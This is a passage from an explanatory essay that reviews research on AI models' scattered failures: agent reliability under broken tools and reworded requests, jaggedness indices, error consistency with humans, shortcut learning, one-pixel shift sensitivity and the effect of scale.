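Some errors on easy questions may follow a rule that the difficulty scale doesn't capture. The sum 24427 + 7120 has one carry and scores about 35 on that scale. A 60-digit number plus a two-digit number can also have just one carry, so it counts as equally easy, but the model has to copy many more digits correctly. Someone who knew how long the numbers were, as well as how many carries the sum had, might find those failures less surprising.

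A model could degrade gracefully by declining to answer questions that are too hard for it, much as Dhall's program cuts back to its critical services. Zhou and colleagues found that models with extra training to follow instructions left fewer questions unanswered than older models did and gave more wrong answers instead, though many of the older models' non-answers were stray text rather than refusals. The models also did not reliably decline more often as questions got harder.

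People didn't make up for this by checking the answers. In a separate study, Zhou and colleagues asked participants to judge whether the models' answers were correct. They accepted too many wrong answers for the results to be safe, except on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where checking is simple.

None of the 32 models was a reasoning model, and all are at least three years old. The study shows that average accuracy can decline gradually as questions get harder while models still get some easy questions wrong, but its error rates do not describe 2026 models.

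### Broken tools and reworded requests

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 much newer models, which date from early 2024 to mid-2026 and include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked as agents, meaning that they carried out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a booking system. They attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves searching the web and handling files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The team left out 24 other airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

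One experiment tests something close to what engineers mean by graceful degradation. Rabanser and colleagues made agents' tools fail at random with a probability of 0.2, then divided each agent's accuracy with these failures by its normal accuracy. They capped the score at 1, which means no loss. Most models scored close to 1 on τ-bench and also did well on GAIA, recovering from errors, delays and garbled responses by, for example, trying again.

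Rewording the task caused more trouble. GPT-4o wrote five versions of each request, all meant to have the same meaning. On τ-bench most of the leading models lost little accuracy, but on GAIA several lost a lot. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that rewording does less harm on τ-bench because an airline agent has only a few valid actions. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of the request can lead to a different web search, and later steps build on the mistake. So an agent can degrade gracefully when its tools break and still be oversensitive to wording.

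The rewording score may understate the problem because it compares two averages. An agent that solves 80 out of 100 tasks before the rewording and a different 80 afterwards gets a perfect score of 1, even though many of its answers have flipped.

Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency separately, by running every task five times without changing it. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts at a task, the task scores (2*p* − 1)². Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Because the score drops so sharply, a low average doesn't mean that most answers change from run to run. All the models had low consistency by this measure, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, which probably explains why some models were more consistent on harder tasks.

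The agents also rated their confidence after each task. Newer models' ratings were closer to their actual success rates, particularly for Anthropic's Claude models. But ratings can be accurate on average without identifying the failures. If System A or System B rated its confidence at 90% on every question, the ratings would match its success rate exactly but wouldn't show which answers were more likely to be wrong. On τ-bench, newer models were generally better at giving lower ratings to the tasks they failed. On GAIA, they had not clearly improved, and some of the most recent models were worse.

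Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in overall reliability. That conclusion depends partly on how they combined the scores. There are also only 26 airline tasks, so each one accounts for almost four percentage points. On each benchmark, they tested the models with just one set of tools and instructions, and another set might give different results. The contrast between broken tools and reworded requests depends less on how they combined the scores, because it compares two separate scores.

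### Jaggedness across tasks

Jaggedness more commonly refers to differences in a model's performance between tasks rather than between similar inputs. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a way to quantify it.

They start by comparing a model with people on each task. The z-score is *z* = (*x* − *μ*)/*σ*, where *x* is the model's score, *μ* is the human average and *σ* is the standard deviation of human scores. A *z* of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation above the human average. To stop one extreme result from dominating, they cap *z* at a chosen limit, such as 3 in either direction. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of the model's z-scores across all *N* tasks:

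*J* = √((1/*N*) Σ(*zᵢ* − *z̄*)²)

Here *zᵢ* is the capped z-score on task *i*, *z̄* is the average of these z-scores, and Σ is the sum over tasks. A model with the same z-score on every task has a *J* of 0, whether it is above or below people.

Morris and colleagues calculate *J* for Gemini 2.5 Pro as an example. The model scored 13.20 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, against a human average of 6.24 and a standard deviation of 3.5, so *z* is 1.99. It scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, against a human average of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8 points, so *z* is −1.02. The two *z* values average about 0.49, and each lies about 1.50 from that average, so *J* is 1.50. *J* fell to 0.91 for the later Gemini 3 Pro, mainly because the model had improved more on the puzzles than in mathematics.

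*J* depends on which people the model is compared with. The mathematics baseline comes from experts, while the puzzle baseline is closer to the general population. Compared with ordinary adults, the model would probably reach the cap of 3 in mathematics, which would raise *J* to about 2.0. Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only to illustrate the method.

The index can't detect scattered failures within a task, because it uses only one score per task. Suppose someone expanded the visual puzzles into families of ten variants. One model solves every variant in 41% of the families and none in the rest. Another has an independent 41% chance of solving each variant. Both score about 41%, so both have a *z* of about −1.02 and, with the same mathematics score, a *J* of about 1.50. But the first model's family consistency is 41%, while the second's is almost zero.

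*J* is therefore no evidence of whether a model's failures are predictable or pointillistic. A model could match the human average on every task, giving a *J* of 0, and still fail on scattered rewordings. Another could have a high *J* but fail predictably, excelling at arithmetic and failing every visual puzzle. The Yale Review essay also counts failures on similar problems as jaggedness, which the index doesn't measure.

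Scoring each task by family consistency instead of accuracy would make the index sensitive to scattered failures. Researchers would also have to measure how consistently people answer the same families.

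## Are the failures real, or products of the tests?

Most of the failures are real, but some tests make them look more common than they are, or less like human errors. Critics object that the inputs are unfamiliar to the system, that a machine need not judge similarity as people do, that testers pick the worst of several results, and that people make uneven errors too. Each objection holds for only part of the evidence.

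### Unfamiliar data

Machine learning relies on the assumption that the inputs a system receives in use come from the same source as its training data. This is known as the i.i.d. assumption, short for "independent and identically distributed". When it doesn't hold, there is no reason to expect good results. In a 2019 blog post responding to Marcus, the software company BigML argued that researchers had known this for decades and that errors on strange images surprised almost no one in the field.

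BigML's post gives an invented dataset of eight people, with their height, weight, sex and number of pregnancies. Everyone taller than 70 inches is a man and everyone else is a woman, so a simple program learns to predict sex from height alone. It would label a 71-inch-tall woman who has been pregnant as a man. Any adult would see the mistake, but the dataset includes nobody like her, so height alone is enough to classify everyone in it correctly. The post treats the strange images that fool classifiers as the same kind of case.

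This explains much of the failure on the overturned bus, since Alcorn and colleagues found no similar poses in the training photographs. But it doesn't tell users which inputs are unfamiliar to a system. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* that image researchers have no agreed measure of unfamiliarity either. Without one, it is easy to call any input out-of-distribution after a system fails on it.

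Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, avoided the problem by generating all the images themselves. They rendered about half a million training pictures of everyday objects, choosing the lighting and the camera's position, direction, tilt and zoom at random from fixed ranges. The test pictures used settings from the same ranges, so no view or lighting in the test was out-of-distribution.

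Then they took pictures that a network had labelled correctly and searched for an error close by. They changed the camera or lighting settings slightly, always within the original ranges, and moved towards settings that made an error more likely.

| Network | Accuracy on random test pictures | Error found by moving the camera | Error found by changing the light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anti-aliased network (built to tolerate shifts) | 82% | 45% | 40% |
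| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 25% |
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 42% |
| DeiT, distilled version | 64% | 86% | 55% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 65% |

The last two columns give the share of correctly labelled pictures for which the search found an error. For ResNet18, the camera settings changed by an average of only 1.83% of their range. Madan and colleagues also found no clear pattern in the camera or lighting settings at which the networks made their ordinary errors. People, by contrast, have more trouble with particular views, such as upside-down ones.

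The search looked for errors, so the 71% doesn't measure how often small camera movements cause them. These networks also got between 18% and 42% of ordinary test pictures wrong, so many of their correct answers may have been right by only a small margin.

A simpler experiment in the same paper shows that highly accurate networks can also make errors on familiar data, so low accuracy isn't the whole explanation. The networks had to separate two groups of points, which are far simpler than photographs. Each point had 20 coordinates, all between −10 and 10 in one group and all between 20 and 40 in the other. The networks were over 99% accurate on new points, but the search still found an error near practically every correctly labelled point unless the training set was very large.

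Newer image networks can also be sensitive to tiny changes. In one example from *Lost in Translation* (2024), shifting a picture by one pixel made both DINOv2 and OpenCLIP inconsistent. GPT-4 almost always solved the Alice problem with four brothers and one sister, but almost never with one brother and four sisters. It is hard to see how only one of those versions could be familiar data.

BigML's post concedes that "subtle, non-adversarial changes in the input data" can break many models. It argues that this often doesn't matter much, citing speech recognition as a technology that works well enough to be useful. That is a reasonable point about usefulness, but it accepts that the failures are real. The objection that the tests produce the failures is strong for overturned buses but weak for two-pixel shifts and swapped numbers.

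### Similarity as people judge it

An image of a bus on its side has little in common, pixel by pixel, with an image of an upright one. By that measure, people are unusual in calling both a bus. Morris and colleagues accept a version of this point when they call jaggedness "inherently anthropocentric".

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, makes a related argument from psychology. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested. Babies know something about gravity even though they are too clumsy to keep hold of their toys. When psychologists show them an object floating without support, they stare at it for longer, as if surprised. Firestone argues that a machine's strange answers might also come from superficial limits, and proposes three ways to make comparisons fairer.

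One way to make the comparison fair is to give the machine the limits of human vision. Some changes that fool classifiers are too faint for the human eye to pick up, so people could not be fooled by them. In one experiment that Firestone describes, researchers put a model of the retina in front of several networks and looked for changes that still made the networks call a cat a dog. These changes added visibly doglike features, and people who saw the pictures briefly also said "dog".

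Researchers can also test people under the machine's limits. A classifier with 1,000 categories can't answer "a striped pattern that looks a bit like a crossword". Firestone and a colleague showed people such patterns along with a few of the classifier's labels, and people chose the classifier's label more often than chance would predict. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* later disputed their analysis, but its own re-analysis still found agreement above chance.

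Firestone's third suggestion is to adapt the task to each species, as psychologists do when they reward children with stickers and rats with water. People can recognize an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks below a critical size, when their accuracy suddenly collapses. Networks' accuracy also collapses suddenly when the patches are chosen to suit networks. It had seemed to decline gradually in an earlier study, but the researchers had chosen those patches to suit people.

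Some differences remain after all three adjustments. Firestone's example is judging whether two simple shapes are the same. The networks had only two possible answers, the shapes were easy to see, and nothing about the task obviously favoured people. For one such problem, people needed six examples to learn the rule, while the best network was not significantly better than chance after a million.

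The list of labels didn't force Inception-v3 to misclassify the bus, since "school bus" was one of its 1,000 categories. The model may still have had some relevant competence that the test didn't bring out.

Hidden competence is not much help, though, to someone relying on the system. A driver needs the car to respond to the bus, whatever its network has stored about buses. It is fair to apply human standards of similarity when the task determines which inputs should get the same answer. An overturned school bus is still a school bus, and Alice's brother has the same sisters however someone phrases the question. It is also fair when a company offers a system as a replacement for a person's judgement, because customers will assume that a system that succeeds on one case will succeed on similar ones.

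The human standard is less appropriate when the system's limits are clear and its users know them. Nobody should complain that a program for reading typed letters fails on handwriting, even if the words are the same. And Firestone's adjustments are essential for judging whether a network represents objects the way a brain does, because a wrong answer alone can't settle that question.

### The worst of several variants

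Suppose a system has an independent 10% chance of failing each variant of a question. A tester who writes five variants and counts the question as failed if the system fails any of them will report a failure rate of 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With 20 variants, the rate is 88%. Either way, a user who asks the question once has a 10% chance of getting a wrong answer.

The inflation depends on the failures being independent, as they are in the imaginary System B. System A fails whole families, so its figure would stay at 10%. Comparing the worst result with a random one therefore shows how much the failures cluster.

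In Jia and Liang's tests, the average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4 with the worst added sentence for each question, but only to about 47 with a random one. Choosing the worst sentence therefore accounts for about 11 points of the 39-point drop, and the other 28 occur without that selection.

The gap is much smaller than independent failures would produce. If we treat F1 roughly as a success rate, a system with a 47% chance of coping with each sentence would cope with two only 22% of the time, and with all five only 2%. The worst-case score was 36.4, which means that the systems tended to fail on all the sentences for a question or on none. This makes sense, since the sentences for each question were five people's corrections of the same computer-generated statement.

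Even the random sentences came from a set that Jia and Liang had designed to resemble the question. The 28-point drop is a fair estimate of the damage from that kind of sentence, but not of the damage from irrelevant sentences in general.

Worst-case scoring also makes people look worse than they are. Even without distractors, a careful reader who makes random errors on 7.4% of questions would make at least one error in five readings 32% of the time. If a study scores machines on the worst of five attempts and people on one, part of the difference between them comes from the scoring.

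The gap between a model's best and worst scores has a similar problem, because it tends to grow with the number of versions tested. This applies to Gemma2-9B's 12-point gap on GSM-Symbolic, which came from 50 sets of questions.

Worst-case testing is still the right method if someone might deliberately search for an input that breaks the system, or if the system will receive the same request in thousands of forms and a single failure would be serious. But people often quote worst-case figures as if they measured how often the system will fail, when they show only whether someone can find a variant that fails.

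### People's errors are uneven too

Fluent English speakers sometimes say "swimmed", and most people lose track of a sentence with three clauses nested inside one another. In Ollikka and colleagues' experiment, people recognized almost every rotated object when they had time, but missed many when the picture disappeared after 40 milliseconds. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring nonhumans against an inflated idea of human competence. Critics do this when they compare a machine's worst performance with a person's best.

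So it isn't enough to show that machines make scattered errors. A more useful comparison is whether they make errors on the same inputs as people. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure of this called error consistency. It takes two observers who have answered the same questions and counts how often they are both right or both wrong. It then corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

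*κ* = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

If the observers have accuracies *p* and *q* and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Suppose two people see the same 100 pictures and each names 80 correctly. By chance, they would both be right on 64 and both wrong on 4, so the expected agreement is 0.68. If they are actually both right on 72 and both wrong on 12, the observed agreement is 0.84, and *κ* (kappa) is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. A *κ* of 1 means they make errors on the same pictures, and 0 means they share no more errors than chance would produce.

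Geirhos and colleagues compared ten people with several image networks on a set of pictures. Some of the pictures combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin.

| Observers compared | Average *κ* on these pictures |
| --- | --- |
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
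| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S was designed to resemble the primate visual system, but its errors were much closer to an ordinary network's than to a person's. When a picture's shape and texture conflict, people and networks are likely to answer differently, because people usually go by the shape and many networks go by the texture. On silhouettes, which have no texture, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy made more humanlike errors.

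People's errors are partly scattered even from another person's point of view, since 0.331 is far below 1. But knowing which pictures people find hard helps somewhat in predicting another person's errors and hardly at all in predicting these networks' errors. For pointillistic failure, this difference matters more than the number of errors, because the people who use a system are trying to predict when it will fail.

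Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, explain that *κ* can't be high when two observers have very different accuracies. If a person is right 95% of the time and a network 60% of the time, *κ* can't exceed about 0.15, even if the network misses every picture that the person misses. Their simulations also showed that a test with 400 pictures could leave *κ* with an uncertainty range about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the gap between people and machines in an influential benchmark. When they recalculated that benchmark's results with proper error ranges, the overall gap between people and machines held up, but many of the differences between models were not statistically significant.

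That benchmark comes from *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and Mitzkus, 2021). By then, the best networks were more accurate than people on most of its sets of distorted pictures, but they still got different pictures wrong than people did. Xu and colleagues sorted the distortions by how much they lowered human accuracy, then re-examined the same data. Models trained on both images and text made the most consistently humanlike errors, but no model's errors matched a person's nearly as closely as two people's errors matched each other.

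The strongest evidence that this gap may be closing comes from *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026), which tested 45 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 80 silhouettes that ten people had already classified. Pairs of people had an average *κ* of 0.489, ranging from 0.150 to 0.812. Thirty-four models were more accurate than people, and four of those matched or exceeded the human average for *κ*, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. The other 30 fell below that average, with a median *κ* of 78% of the human figure.

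The test used only 80 pictures, so the ranking of the top few models is not reliable. The comparison of accuracy also favours the machines, because people saw each silhouette for just 200 milliseconds. Silhouettes were already unusual in 2020, in that better networks made more humanlike errors on them, so a match there may not extend to other tasks. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) found that the models' error patterns on six chart-reading tests were reliably distinguishable from people's.

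There is only weak evidence of how people handle word problems with irrelevant remarks. Mirzadeh and colleagues' results show how far models' scores fell when a problem mentioned that some kiwis were small, but not how many people would also subtract the small kiwis. The closest human evidence is from Jia and Liang's reading test, where a random distractor lowered people's scores by 3.4 points and those of the 16 systems by about 28. But reading a paragraph is a different task from solving a word problem, and a tired schoolchild might well make the same mistake as the models. Researchers could give half of a group of people the original problems and the other half the versions with remarks, then compare the difference in scores with the models' drop.

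A single odd error doesn't prove that a machine understands nothing, since people make odd errors too. That doesn't excuse the machines' errors, and the image experiments suggest that people find them harder to predict than other people's.

### Controls for a sound test

A test can guard against most of these problems with four controls.

- Testers should give people the same items, with the same choice of answers and a stated time limit. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, argue that claims about an algorithm's success depend on rigorous comparisons of this kind. The useful figure is how much each side loses when the item changes, because people and models may start from different scores.
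- They should run every item several times, including the unchanged original, because answers can also change between runs. Only flips beyond the number that occur between two runs of the same original are evidence of sensitivity to wording.
- They should report results for a randomly chosen variant as well as for the worst one, and say how many variants they tried. The random result estimates how often a user would see a failure from variants of that kind, and the worst result shows whether a determined search can find one.
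- They should have several people answer or review each changed item without seeing the intended answer, and set aside items on which they disagree. Jia and Liang's distractors held up when they checked a sample by hand, but a model that stumbles on the GSM-NoOp question about donating loaves and muffins may be responding to a real ambiguity.

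## What causes these failures, and does scale remove them?

Pointillistic failures can occur because a network lacks training examples of the kind it gets wrong, or because it relies on a cue that works only on its training data. The network's design can also make it sensitive to details that shouldn't matter.

Larger models and more varied training data have removed many of the errors that researchers reported, but models still fail on inputs close to ones they get right. Leading models from 2025 and 2026 change some of their answers when someone rewords a question or reorders the pictures.

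### Gaps in the training data

The simplest explanation is that networks do well on inputs like their training data and badly on others. If so, failures should be rare where training examples are plentiful, and networks with the same training data should fail on the same inputs.

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested both predictions. They moved 1,000 ImageNet photographs by one pixel and checked whether the predicted label changed. They also measured how closely each photograph resembled its ten nearest matches in the training set. The label almost never changed for photographs that closely resembled their matches, but it changed nearly 30% of the time for those that resembled them least. Three networks of different designs had similar failure rates at each level of resemblance.

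Photographers' habits left large gaps in the training pictures. Nearly all the pictures of Tibetan terriers, for example, were close-ups with the dog's face in the middle. Training crops each photograph at random, so a network sees the same terrier in many slightly different positions. The network can then learn to ignore small shifts in close-ups of terriers without learning to ignore them when the dog is far away.

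Gaps in the training data don't explain every failure. Madan and colleagues found errors on pictures close to ones the model labelled correctly, even though the training and test pictures came from the same range of views and lighting.

### Shortcuts and features that people don't see

A network can also get the right answer for the wrong reason. One network, described in The Yale Review, accurately classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. But it was more likely to answer "malignant" if the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers often appeared in the training photographs of malignant lesions.

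*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learns the positions and ignores the shapes, so it mislabels a star in a moon's position.

This explanation predicts failures wherever the cue doesn't match the correct answer. More data of the same kind won't help, because the cue still predicts the correct answer in that data. Adding photographs of benign lesions with rulers would help, but someone first has to notice that the model relies on the ruler.

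Some cues that help a network classify pictures are impossible for a person to notice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) changed the pixels of ordinary pictures very slightly until a network misclassified them, for example answering "cat" for a picture of a dog. They labelled each changed picture with the network's answer, which looked wrong to a person, and trained a new network on only these pictures. The new network still did far better than chance on ordinary pictures with correct labels, so the slight changes must have contained patterns that help to identify real cats.

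A network that uses such patterns can fail when they change, and the person looking at the picture has no warning. The experiment is good evidence about changes designed to fool a network, but it has much less bearing on overturned buses, where the change is obvious.

### Equally accurate models that differ elsewhere

Training data rarely determine what a network should do with every input. In Marcus's number-copying example, "copy all four digits" and "copy the first three and write 0" give the same answers for every even binary number. Accuracy on even numbers therefore can't show which rule a network has learned.

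In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained the same image network many times, changing only the random numbers that set its starting state and the order of its training examples. The networks had almost identical accuracy on ordinary test pictures, but their accuracy varied much more on some kinds of damaged pictures, such as pixelated ones. The researchers call this underspecification.

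If underspecification causes these failures, retraining a model should change which inputs it fails on, and equally good models should fail on different inputs. Meaningless letter strings affected different questions for different models, which fits this prediction. Failures on rotated objects look more like the result of a gap in the training data, because networks tended to fail on the same pictures. Neither comparison isolates the cause, because the models also differed in design and training data.

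### How a one-pixel shift can change a label

Most of the older image classifiers in these experiments are convolutional networks, which check every position in a picture for the same small patterns. If the picture moves one pixel to the right, the network's responses should move with it, and their total should stay the same.

Subsampling makes a network sensitive to small shifts in an image. To save computation, the network keeps only some of its responses, such as every second one. For example, a detector might respond only when a dog's eye is exactly in the centre of its view. If the network keeps the responses at even-numbered positions, it registers an eye at position 10 but misses one at position 11.

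Networks repeat this step in several layers. InceptionResNetV2, which Azulay and Weiss tested, keeps about one position in 60 in each direction, so its design guarantees an unchanged total for only about one shift in 3,600.

Engineers usually deal with this by blurring a signal before subsampling it, so that each remaining number also reflects its neighbours. Azulay and Weiss give a small example of why blurring may not be enough in a neural network.

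| Step | Original signal | Signal moved by one place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
| Blur | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 |
| Keep every second number | 0 4 4 0 | 1 6 1 0 |
| Keep only numbers above 5 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 6 0 0 |

After the third step, both versions still add up to 8. The last step, which imitates the thresholds inside a neural network, changes the totals to 0 and 6.

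When researchers shrank a picture, placed it on a larger background and moved it by one pixel, networks with added blurring still changed their labels about 15% of the time. Training on more shifted pictures helped mainly with pictures prepared in the same way. A small network without any subsampling was unaffected by shifts and about as accurate as one with subsampling, but this design needs too much computing power for large pictures.

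Subsampling makes the network sensitive to shifts, and the network learns to compensate on images similar to its training data. More training data should therefore reduce the errors, and a design that isn't sensitive to shifts should remove them.

### Common and rare text

Language models learn by predicting text, so they get far more practice with common phrases and tasks than with rare ones. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested whether this affects tasks where it should be irrelevant. One task was decoding a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The steps are the same whatever the message says, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one.

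This explanation predicts errors where the task, the wording or the answer is rare, so someone who knows how common these are can foresee some of the errors. Scale should help because more training text contains more examples of everything, but some answers will always be rarer than others. In a 2024 follow-up, McCoy and colleagues found that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did much better than earlier models on rare versions of tasks, but it still did better when the answer was probable than when it was improbable.

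### Marcus's explanation: no internal models

Marcus thinks the underlying problem is that these systems lack explicit internal models, meaning stored records of which things exist, their properties and how they relate, which the system updates as events unfold. Reasoning over such a record also requires rules that hold for every case, and his number-copying network is an example of how a system fails without them.

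The network learned from pairs such as 0010 and 0010, or 1010 and 1010. When Marcus gave it 0011, it returned 0010, and it turned 1001 into 1000. (His table also has 1101 turning into 1110. That may be a misprint, since the explanation below would give 1100.)

A network of this type, called a multilayer perceptron, has separate connections for each digit. During training, the last input and the correct last output are always 0. The training procedure therefore only pushes the last output towards 0. The usual procedure adjusts a connection in proportion to the signal it carries, so it never adjusts the connections from the last input. Nothing the network learns about copying the first digit carries over to the last one. Marcus reported that adding layers or making them larger did not help.

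A person quickly sees the rule *f*(*x*) = *x*, in which *x* can be any number. Ordinary computer programs use variables in the same way, which Marcus calls symbol manipulation. He accepts that engineers could patch this particular network, for instance by adding odd numbers to its training data or by making it use one set of connections for every digit. The first change fills a gap in the data, while the second builds in the assumption that all digits work alike.

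GPT-2's answers to two simple questions illustrate what Marcus thinks language models lack. In the first, someone has dropped their clothes off at the dry cleaners and hasn't collected them yet, and GPT-2 has to say where the clothes are. It answered "at my mom's house". In the second, there are six frogs on a log, two leave and three join. GPT-2 said there were seventeen frogs, but the correct answer is seven.

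Both answers are the right kind, a place and a number. Marcus concluded that GPT-2 had learned what sort of word comes next but had not kept track of the clothes or the frogs. A program with an explicit model would store the number of frogs and update it twice.

He then predicted that AI systems will "forever resemble GPT-2" unless they represent the world in detailed, structured internal models and reason over them. They would get some things right, but people couldn't count on them, particularly when circumstances differ from the training data.

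Marcus reported a similar error in GPT-3, a much larger model, in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). He and the computer scientist Ernie Davis gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who had poured a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die. Marcus also pointed to a 2021 competition in the computer game NetHack, whose dungeon is different in every game. A program based on symbol manipulation beat the best deep-learning entries 3 to 1.

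According to *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, the leading models had become reliable at elementary arithmetic by March 2026, so Marcus was wrong if he meant that language models would keep failing at questions like the one about the frogs. His broader claim, that people won't be able to count on such systems, has held up better. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' overall reliability improved only slightly over two years, while accuracy rose rapidly.

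The condition in Marcus's prediction makes it hard to test. If a model becomes reliable, Marcus could reply that it must have acquired internal models after all. Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that a network learning to predict text also learns a model of the world, and The Yale Review contrasts his view with that of researchers who disagree. Many current systems also run code to do arithmetic. Marcus could count these as hybrids of the kind he favours, as he does AlphaGo, the Go program that combines neural networks with a conventional search. A fair test would need to detect internal models without relying on how often the system is right.

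### Image classifiers with more data

If gaps in the training data cause these failures, larger and more varied training sets should make the failures rarer. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared 204 image models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Most techniques for making models robust did not protect against natural changes, such as photographs from a different source. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which helped in several cases but left most of the drop in accuracy.

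CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million captioned pictures. In its developers' tests, CLIP scored 72.3% on ObjectNet, a collection of pictures of household objects in unusual positions and settings, while an ordinary network with equal accuracy on ImageNet scored 32.6%. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) traced most of CLIP's robustness to the variety of its training pictures, and found that the number of pictures and the captions contributed little. This is consistent with the older networks failing because of gaps in their training data.

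But CLIP's ability to read also caused a new kind of error. When someone put a piece of paper with the word "iPod" on it in front of an apple, CLIP labelled the apple an iPod, an example Marcus mentions in Nautilus.

More data has helped less with one-pixel shifts. *Lost in Translation* compares several networks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, shifting each one as if the camera had turned very slightly.

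| Network | Accuracy | Labels that changed after a random one-pixel shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 5.5% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3% | 5.6% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 2.4% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% | 2.1% |
| AFC, designed to ignore shifts | 74.9% | 1.0% |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 82.7% | 0.5% |

OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on two billion pictures, was no steadier than the much older ResNet-50. The two models' accuracy figures aren't directly comparable because the researchers measured them differently. DINOv2, another large-scale model, changed its labels less than half as often as ResNet-50. But ConvNeXt-L, which the researchers did not class as a large-scale model, did slightly better still.

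The paper's much higher headline figure, about 40%, is the share of pictures for which at least one of the possible one-pixel shifts changed a network's closest match. The researchers found this match by using each network's internal description of a picture to pick the most similar of 1,300 other pictures of the same kind of object. Most of the pictures whose match changed kept their labels, but the changes matter to people who build other software on these descriptions.

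Changes to the design worked better than extra data. One such change, crop selection, uses a fixed scoring rule to choose which part of the picture the network sees. After a small shift, the rule usually picks the same part, so the network receives exactly the same pixels. This needs no retraining, but it lowered DINOv2's accuracy by about 1.5 points.

*Alias-Free ViT* (2025) redesigned a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, to avoid the subsampling problem. The share of pictures that kept their label after a random shift rose from 91.4% to 99.5%, while accuracy fell from 82.0% to 81.8%. In that test, pixels that left one side of the picture reappeared on the other, which doesn't happen when a camera moves. AFC keeps all its labels under shifts of that kind but still changes some under realistic ones.

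### Larger vision-language models

Vision-language models have the same weakness. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) describe a model that correctly answered that a picture showed two monarch butterflies, then answered that it didn't when the picture was shifted two pixels to the left. They tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 560 pictures with shifts of up to 16 pixels. A single shift changed GPT-4o's answer 8% of the time, and 19% of the pictures had at least one shift that changed its answer. Gemini's figures were 7% and 17%.

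Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, scored 6% and 17% on the full collection those pictures came from. GPT-4o is more capable than Qwen2.5-VL-7B but was no steadier.

GPT-4o also had far more trouble than the older LLaVA-1.5-7B with text inside a picture. When the researchers printed an instruction such as "Answer 'Yes'" across the pictures, GPT-4o changed at least one answer for 92% of them, compared with 9% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. As in the apple and iPod example, a new ability led to a new kind of error, because a model that reads well and follows instructions can act on text that an older model would overlook.

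In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) compared models of different sizes from the same families. They shifted, cropped, resized and rotated pictures or added text to them, then counted how many pictures had at least one change that altered the model's answer.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Pictures with a changed answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL | 2 billion | 61.7% | 37.6% |
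| Qwen3-VL | 4 billion | 65.4% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 8 billion | 65.7% | 39.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.5 billion | 33.0% | 19.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 7 billion | 55.9% | 25.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 47.0% | 47.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 53.0% | 67.1% |

In every family, the larger models were more accurate but no more stable. Shifting the pictures changed 694 of the smallest Qwen model's answers from right to wrong and 618 from wrong to right.

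The last column overstates how much harmless changes affect the models. It counts a picture if any of its many versions changed the answer, and some versions had text such as "Answer is X" printed on them. For the smallest Qwen model, shifts alone changed the answer on 16.8% of the pictures. The smallest LLaVA model, which got only a third of the questions right, may look steady partly because it kept giving the same answer whatever the picture showed.

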